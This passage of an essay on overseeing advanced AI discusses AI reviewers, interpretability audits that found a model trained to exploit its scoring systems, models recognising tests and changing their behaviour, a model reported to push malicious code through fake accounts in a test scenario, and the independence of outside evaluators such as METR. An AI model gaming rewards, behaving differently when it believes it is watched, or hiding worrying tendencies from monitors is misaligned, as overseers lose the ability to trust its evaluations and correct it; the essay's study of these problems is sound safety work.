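A company could instead use an older model or a competitor's model as the reviewer. An older model might be easier to trust but fail to understand what the stronger one was doing, while a competitor's best model might understand it but have problems of its own. People can check much of an AI reviewer's work for now, but with a superhuman system, they would have to trust the reviewer's judgement on the questions they could not answer themselves.

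### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, which may contain information that doesn't appear in its output. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers. They then asked four teams, who did not know this, to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send it questions failed. This is good evidence for giving evaluators deeper access, although searching the training data also helped.

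A disagreement in October 2026 shows why evaluators want this kind of evidence. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested in a scenario based on the supply-chain attack. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict the same good behaviour, so more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

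Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.2 internally recognized when it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and an AI judge scored them. The judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

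cheema's complaint is that Anthropic said little or nothing about how the choices changed. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. The 43% therefore shows that test recognition is common, but it can't tell readers how far to adjust the audit's other results. Researchers could try suppressing the internal signs of test recognition and running the same scenarios again.

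All of this assumes that researchers have correctly identified what a pattern of activity means. They can check their tools on a model they have given a hidden goal, but a goal that arises by accident might look different. A superhuman system might use concepts that no person has a name for. If developers trained models to produce reassuring internal readings, the models might learn to hide the signs of a worrying tendency instead of losing it.

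### What carries over to stronger systems

People disagree about whether the institutions that grew up around capability tests will still be useful when the tests no longer work. Those who think so can point to METR's reviews of Anthropic, which went in a year from checking a written case about sabotage to studying the company's internal records. METR now lists Amazon, along with the four developers in its company-wide report, among its past partners in pilot risk assessments. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May and October 2026 reviews but didn't. For the November assessment, METR reported only a right to redact.

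Much of what reviewers learned in that year will also apply to stronger models. Someone who has spotted a leading question in a survey about Opus 4.6 can spot one in a survey about its successors. Outside review can also uncover mistakes that people can understand without superhuman ability. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident because it was preparing transcripts for METR, before METR had read them.

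Companies' habits of disclosure could also last. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses admissions in the August report that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either mistake from the finished models, and both affect how much to trust later tests.

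The opposing view is that good institutions can't make up for missing science. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic looks good if safety mainly requires competent operations and people who care about the future, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Someone who agrees with Hubinger could believe every reassuring review of today's models and still doubt that the reviewers would recognise a dangerous successor.

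A respected evaluator could make matters worse by lending credibility to a system it can't judge. METR's October review contained severe criticism, but a company could accurately summarise it as an outside body agreeing that risk was low. Evaluators also have reasons to be tactful. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and that its need for good relationships influenced how it ran the four-company assessment. One reader of that report commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." During the November study, a METR team member disclosed that they had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked their work.

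In both May and October, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so its record so far doesn't suggest that it simply approves what companies tell it. METR was able to agree with the conclusion because the models still had limits it could recognise.

The harder case will come when reviewers can't tell whether a model is safe and have to say so. They could do this without being smarter than the model, as long as they were honest about their evidence. Experienced reviewers would still be valuable if that answer made a company wait or add protections. But Anthropic's current policy would let the company publish the answer and continue, and giving METR more staff or access would not change that.
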